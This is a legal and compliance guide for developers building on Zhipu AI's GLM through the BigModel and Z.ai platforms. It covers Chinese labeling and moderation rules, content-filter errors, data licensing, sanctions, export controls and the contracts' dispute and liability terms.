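Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires labels on generated images, video and similar content. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), in force since 1 September 2025, explain in more detail how to label it. They require explicit labels that people can readily notice and implicit labels in a file's metadata, which is stored with the file but not normally visible to viewers. For a text chatbot, a clear notice beside the conversation can serve as the explicit label. A downloadable image needs a label on the picture and another in the metadata.

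Clause 4.6 of the BigModel agreement forbids developers from deleting, altering or hiding "in any way" the labels that the platform puts in its output. Many image tools strip metadata when they compress or convert a file, and the clause has no exception for accidents. Developers should therefore check the file that users download, not just the one Zhipu returns. If the product needs its own label, it is safer to add it and leave Zhipu's in place.

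Regulators enforce these rules. In 2026, they sanctioned apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labeling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

Article 14 requires a provider to keep records when users break the law, but article 11 forbids it to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep messages that identify a user. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but this does not justify storing every conversation in full indefinitely. A reasonable logging system keeps a pseudonymous user number, the time, the model version, the check results and the action taken. It stores flagged text separately, where only a few reviewers can access it.

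Article 15 of the Measures requires the developer to provide an easy way to complain and to publish its complaint procedure and a time limit for replies. The Measures don't set that limit, so the developer should choose one its staff can meet even during holidays.

### Error 1301 and the moderation endpoint

GLM's output passes through an automatic filter, and Zhipu warns in clause 8.3 that some flawed or unsuitable content may get through. In October 2024, the filter blocked a passage about foreign travelers in Xinjiang that a software developer was translating from a PDF with GLM-4. Zhipu's server returned HTTP status 400 and error 1301, with a message that the input or output might contain unsafe or sensitive content. Google and Azure both translated the passage. The developer published the log in *智谱 AI 这个错误也是代表我调用成功了?* (2024), a post on the programming site CSDN.

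The response also had a "contentFilter" field, with a level of 1 and the role "assistant". The role suggests that the filter flagged the translation, not the original text. This is one case from 2024, so it doesn't show how often the filter blocks harmless text today. Developers should check Zhipu AI's documentation pages on error codes and content review for the current meanings of the code and level numbers before building alerts on them. Software should treat 1301 differently from a network failure, because retrying the same text, as the translation program was apparently set up to do, is unlikely to help.

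Developers can run a second check with BigModel's moderation endpoint. It accepts up to 2,000 characters of text, or an image smaller than 10 MB and between 20 × 20 and 6,000 × 6,000 pixels. Zhipu AI recommends 30 seconds for video and 60 for audio. The endpoint returns one of five results, each with a suggested action:

| Result | Meaning | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | Normal | Let it through |
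| REVIEW | Suspicious | Let it through and have a person review it afterward |
| BLOCK | Ordinary violation | Block it; the conversation may continue |
| REJECT | Violation | Block it and end the conversation |
| HIGH | High risk | Block it and withdraw the user's input too |

The response includes a request ID and a list of risk types, both worth logging. Zhipu says it also includes the specific risky passage, but the documented response format has no field for it, so reviewers may have to find it themselves.

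Long answers need to be split for checking, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a harmless quotation from the sentence that explains it. Overlapping the pieces by a few sentences reduces that risk. Streaming shows an answer word by word as the model writes it, so the user may read the text before the check finishes. It is safer for a public chatbot to hold each passage until the result is available.

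### One chatbot and three messages

Suppose a company in Chengdu runs a public city guide on GLM. It has completed the required filings and shows the model's name and number on its product page. A visitor asks where to eat hotpot near a museum. The company's server gives the message an internal number and sends the text to the moderation endpoint, which returns PASS. GLM then writes an answer, the platform's filter lets it through, and a second moderation check also returns PASS. The visitor sees the answer under a notice that it is AI-generated, and the server logs the two request IDs.

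The next day a student asks how many people died in Sichuan's seventeenth-century wars, and the endpoint returns BLOCK. The software withholds the question from GLM and offers the student a link for reporting a mistake. A reviewer reads the complaint and sees that it concerns an ordinary history question. Because the endpoint only recommends an action, the reviewer can override it, send the question to GLM and record the reason. With error 1301, the reviewer would have had fewer options, because the platform would not have delivered an answer to release. The company could then write a reply by hand or ask Zhipu to examine the case.

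The third message is about a named restaurant. GLM falsely replies that the owner was convicted of selling contaminated cooking oil. Both checks return PASS because a calmly worded false claim about a real person looks much like a true one, and the visitor reads the reply. Two days later the owner complains.

| Log entry | Hotpot | History | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the question | PASS | BLOCK | PASS |
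| Check on the answer | PASS | PASS, after the override | PASS |
| First action | Show | Withhold | Show |
| Final decision | No change | Release; reviewer's reason recorded | Remove, prevent repeats, report |

To deal with the false accusation, the company should delete the stored answer, stop the chatbot from repeating the claim and keep the relevant log. It should then report the content to the authorities, send Zhipu the request details and reply to the owner within its published time limit.

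The student is the company's user, so the company is responsible for the blocked question as a service problem. Zhipu doesn't guarantee that the platform is accurate or free of errors, so the company would have little chance of recovering any loss from Zhipu. The company also chose to override the result, and it would be responsible if the reviewer had released something illegal.

The company is also responsible to the regulator for the accusation, because article 9 has no exception for content that passed a filter. The PASS results and a quick response may help show that the company took care. Zhipu has its own duty under article 14 to deal with the fault in GLM once it learns about it.

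The owner may also sue. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for AI under existing laws such as the Civil Code. The guidance covers false statements by models. If the owner sued Zhipu as well, Zhipu could try to pass the cost to the company in Chengdu under clause 8.1. The company could respond that the fault lay in the model, but it accepted in clause 8.3 that Zhipu doesn't guarantee the truth of what GLM writes.

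## Serving users under the international terms

A developer who serves users outside China through Z.ai does not have to file anything with Chinese regulators. Daily operations differ less from those under BigModel, because Z.ai's terms keep most of BigModel's operating duties but drop the references to Chinese statutes.

### Operating duties

Clause 1(c) of the Additional Terms requires user management, data security, monitoring, warnings and "emergency disposal". The last phrase looks like a literal translation of 应急处置, the BigModel agreement's term for emergency response. Clause 3(c) adds content review and makes the developer responsible for the accuracy, safety and legality of end users' inputs and GLM's outputs. Under clause 1(e), the developer must promptly delete, block or withdraw illegal and harmful information after discovering it or receiving notice of it.

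None of these clauses specifies how much review is enough. Clause 1(c) ties its measures to "applicable laws", so they vary with the product's location, but clause 3(c) requires content review even where local law doesn't. A small app could reasonably start with an automatic filter, a button for reporting bad answers, a log, and someone who can switch the feature off. The main Z.ai terms also require prominent labels on AI output, so developers need them even in countries without a labeling law.

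Clause 1(d) of the Additional Terms requires developers to disclose the model, but clause V.2 of the main terms bans them from mentioning the company's names without written consent. BigModel's terms have the same conflict. On Z.ai, the Additional Terms prevail, so the duty to disclose should override the ban. But clause 1(d) requires disclosure "in accordance with relevant regulations", so a developer in a country with no such regulations may not be able to rely on it. Written consent to a one-line credit, which the developer could request by email, would remove the doubt.

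Clause 1(c) lists "public opinion" among the risks that developers must prevent, which is the strangest holdover from the Chinese wording. The phrase echoes the Chinese test for security assessments, but Singapore law, which governs the Z.ai contract, has no equivalent category. Singapore's 2019 statute on online falsehoods concerns statements that reach people in Singapore, and choosing Singapore law for a contract doesn't extend it to an app in Brazil.

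The phrase probably refers to manipulating opinion. Clause III.5 supports this reading because it bans fabricated discussions and "fake public opinion trends". A developer whose users criticize a government could therefore argue that criticism alone isn't a risk it has to prevent. A tribunal might also resolve the ambiguity against the company that wrote the clause.

### What happens to the data

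Clause 10.3 of BigModel's 2024 agreement gives Zhipu AI a free, worldwide and permanent license to store, edit, publish and adapt customers' text, images, audio and video, except for personal information. Zhipu can pass these rights to third parties. It also uses platform data to improve its products.

The customer keeps ownership, but if a company pastes an unreleased product manual into a prompt, the clause as written lets Zhipu publish it. Zhipu has little reason to do so, but a company with confidential material should still negotiate a separate agreement or keep the material out of its prompts, as clause 3.11 advises. Leaving the platform doesn't help, because the license is permanent and, under clause 8.7, Zhipu has no duty to return data.

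API customers get much better terms on Z.ai. Under clause 4(b) of the Additional Terms, they grant only the rights reasonably necessary to deliver the service. In clause 3(b), the company also promises not to use end users' content to develop or improve the services without explicit agreement. That sentence is in square brackets, which lawyers often use to mark unsettled wording, so the company may have published an unfinished draft. The brackets probably don't matter, because clause IV.7 of the main terms contains the same promise without them.

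The main terms do allow the company to use individual users' content for improvement. A freelancer with a personal account is both an individual and a developer, and the contract has no rule for which description prevails. Freelancers who send client material only through the API have a stronger argument against such use. Feedback is a separate exception that the company may use without restriction, so a bug report shouldn't include a customer's conversation.

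Z.ai's data processing addendum states that the company processes content from API customers and their end users in real time and does not store it ("not saved on our servers"). Yet clause 3(b) lets the company use the same content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Both statements can be true if a filter checks each message as it passes and keeps only a record that a violation occurred. The company would then have little evidence to show a customer who disputes a ban. If it produced an old prompt, the no-storage statement would be false for at least that prompt.

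The statement is also hard to take literally because a service has to hold content for a while to cache a long prompt for reuse or to deliver a video some minutes after the request. The addendum has no exception for this. A customer who uses either feature should ask how long the content stays on the servers.

There is no known independent audit of the no-storage promise, and the addendum gives customers no right to carry one out. Customer data may also leave Singapore. The company "generally" processes it there but may transfer it abroad by lawful means, and the addendum defines the company to include its affiliates. Tracing the network address of api.z.ai would identify the server that receives a request but wouldn't show where the model runs or who can read the logs.

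Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a contract with a data processor to cover audits and the use of subcontractors. Z.ai's addendum has no audit right, no procedure for approving subcontractors and no express duty to report a data breach. It also doesn't name the legal mechanism for transfers to Singapore. A developer who handles Europeans' personal data should get a supplementary agreement before launch or remove the personal data before calling the API.

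### Sanctions, barred regions and military use

Under clause X of the Z.ai terms, customers confirm that they are not on any export control or sanctions list, directly or through ownership, control or affiliation. The clause names United Nations, US and EU lists and three Chinese ones. Neither a US defense company on a Chinese list nor a Chinese company on the US Entity List can therefore give this confirmation.

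The confirmation depends on whether a company is listed, which is a problem when a government suspends the measures that come with a listing. China has suspended measures against 11 US entities on its Unreliable Entity List for a further two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). It did the same for 16 entities on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Suspending the measures doesn't necessarily remove a company from the list, so an affected company should get Z.ai's written agreement before opening an account.

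The rule for end users is narrower than the rule for developers. Clause X.6 forbids use for the benefit of a listed party only where the listing would prohibit that use. A developer can therefore accept a listed customer if the law allows the transaction, but a listed developer can't open an account.

The barred regions are Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Crimea, Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia. The terms don't distinguish between occupied and Ukrainian-held parts of Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia, so they also exclude a software company in Ukrainian-held Zaporizhzhia. The list omits Luhansk, although US and EU sanctions have covered occupied areas there since 2022. A developer who blocks only the listed regions may therefore still break the law.

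Clause X.7 bans use for "military purposes" without defining the term. It clearly covers choosing targets, but it could also cover a chatbot that answers questions about meals at an army base. The clause has no exception for defensive, medical or administrative work, so a developer who serves a defense ministry should assume that the ban applies.

Clause III.11 adds restrictions for customers who use the service in the United States:

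| Type of data | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Technical data, software or content under US export rules | No processing, storage or transmission |
| Health information protected by HIPAA | No processing, storage or transmission |
| Nonpublic financial information under the GLBA | No processing, storage or transmission |
| Personal information of children under 13 | No processing or storage that violates COPPA, the children's privacy law |

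The first row has the widest effect. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most unpublished commercial software in the United States, including software that companies can send to most countries without a license. Read literally, clause III.11 prohibits a programmer in Ohio from asking GLM to fix a bug in an employer's private code. Zhipu surely doesn't intend this, since it sells a coding model to Americans, but the wording is clear enough that a cautious employer should get a written exception.

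### Zhipu and the US Entity List

The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) names Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology and nine related companies, all in China, on the ground that they advance China's military modernization through AI research. Anyone sending them an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations needs a license, and the government reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

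The listing restricts what people supply to Zhipu. It doesn't prohibit them from buying API access or receiving GLM's answers. But an American company that sends proprietary source code to the model through a BigModel account is arguably exporting software to a listed company. The same risk applies to a French company that sends code of US origin, because the rule covers reexports. Published information is generally outside the EAR, so a question about an open-source library doesn't raise this problem.

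The Singapore company isn't among the ten names, so Z.ai is the safer choice for a developer with US-origin material. The restriction could still apply, though, if the Singapore company passed the material to Beijing.

The Singapore company's position could also change. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. It is still unresolved whether the Beijing company owns at least half of the Singapore company. If it does and the rule returns, Z.ai customers will face the same restriction as BigModel customers.

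The US government can also list a Singapore company by name without relying on that rule. It did so in November 2026 with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). That case concerned the suspected diversion of AI chips, so it is weak evidence of how likely the government is to list a company that sells API access.

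Zhipu predicted in January 2025 that its addition to the US Entity List would not materially affect its business, according to a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs. Other US restrictions may now be affecting its customers indirectly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that US limits on advanced computing outside China may delay GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, until 2027. The Z.ai terms let the company change or discontinue services and excuse failures caused by government action, so a customer who has planned a product around an unreleased model has no real claim under them.

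### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict exports of the technology behind GLM. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, was open for comment until 15 November and excludes technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Meanwhile, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad or license the technology for use there.

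A commerce ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that China's proposed export controls would not cover API calls, apps, websites or online software, even when they use a restricted model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the exclusion for API access. A Z.ai customer therefore wouldn't need a Chinese export license to send a prompt and receive an answer.

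Zhipu might still need an export license to run the service. The spokesperson treated deploying a restricted model on overseas servers as an export, with automatic licensing available for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. Z.ai generally provides its services from Singapore. If GLM runs on servers there and contains a restricted technology, moving a new version to Singapore could require a license even though customers' calls to it do not. Models that Zhipu has already released openly should be less likely to need a license because public technology is excluded.

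DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese AI companies, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A developer who depends on a closed GLM model could ask Z.ai whether it has done the same.

The Z.ai terms have their own export clause, XIII.2, which forbids customers to export Z.ai products, or technology containing them, without government approvals and the Z.ai team's consent. Read literally, it would require a Spanish developer to get permission before selling an app in Portugal. But clause 1(a) of the Additional Terms lets developers build applications for end users without territorial limit, and it prevails if the two clauses conflict.

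### Disputes and liability

The two contracts send disputes to different countries and different kinds of tribunal:

| | BigModel | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Mainland Chinese law | Singapore law |
| If negotiation fails | A competent court where Zhipu is based | Arbitration at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) |
| Limit on the platform's liability | Excludes all damages unless the law or a written statement provides otherwise | The greater of six months' payments or $100 |

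A foreign BigModel customer would normally need a Chinese lawyer and documents in Chinese. Clause 6.3 lets courts serve legal papers by text message to the phone number on the account, so a company whose account lists a former employee's number could miss notice of a lawsuit. Article 506 of China's Civil Code limits the exclusion of damages by invalidating terms that exclude liability for personal injury, or for property loss caused intentionally or by gross negligence.

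SIAC arbitration takes place in private before one or more arbitrators, whose decision is final. An award is easier to enforce abroad than a Chinese court judgment, because most countries have joined the New York Convention on arbitration awards. Easier enforcement is useful in a large dispute, but in a small one the fees would exceed anything the customer could win.

Take a customer who pays $40 a month. Over six months the payments come to $240, which is more than $100, so the Singapore company's total liability is limited to $240. The result depends on when the customer pays:

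| Payments | Total in the previous six months | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| $40 in each of the last six months | $240 | $240 |
| $40 in each of the last two months, by a new customer | $80 | $100 |
| One top-up of $480, eight months ago | $0 | $100 |

The last row follows from the wording, which bases the limit on the amount "you paid", not the credit used. API customers may have to prepay, so one who tops up once a year could have a lower limit than one who pays the same total in monthly top-ups. A tribunal might count the credit used during the six months instead, but a customer can avoid the argument by topping up more often.

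Suppose an outage costs this customer $5,000 in refunds to shops. The customer could recover at most $240, and might recover nothing, because clause IX.4 excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. The customer's own liability is unlimited, so if it breaches the terms and causes the Singapore company a $5,000 fine, the company can claim the full amount under clause XII.8. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act can invalidate unreasonable limits in standard contracts, but few customers would pay for an arbitration to find out if it applies.

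### A Z.ai app with users in Shanghai

Suppose a company in Montreal runs a trip-planning chatbot on Z.ai. It adds a Chinese interface for tourists in Canada, and a few months later finds that 3,000 of its users live in Shanghai. Mainland China isn't a barred region, and the Additional Terms don't require the company to move these users to BigModel. But a general clause in the main terms requires it to obey the law wherever people use its product, including the Chinese rules that the Additional Terms omit.

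The Interim Measures cover the app, which may need registration, but the company has no Chinese office and no obvious local regulator. The company would also have to ask whether Zhipu's filing for GLM covers the version on the international platform. Z.ai's terms don't guarantee that it does, or that the Singapore company will help with an application.

The users' messages travel from Shanghai to the company's server in Montreal and then to Z.ai. China's Personal Information Protection Law can also apply here, because it can cover a foreign company that serves people in China. Z.ai's promise not to store content doesn't relieve the company of its own duties, because the Montreal server has a copy.

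The company could block mainland Chinese IP addresses and state in its user terms that it doesn't offer the app in mainland China. This is the sensible choice for a business with no plans there. Some users will still get through with a VPN, but the company can show that it isn't seeking them.

If the Shanghai users are worth keeping, the company should launch a separate Chinese version with a mainland partner, a BigModel account and the necessary registration. Changing the server address in the existing app wouldn't be enough, because the Canadian company would then be sending messages to Beijing under a contract with a permanent content license, and would still have to comply with both Canadian and Chinese law. The two versions should have separate databases to keep Canadian customers' itineraries out of BigModel prompts.
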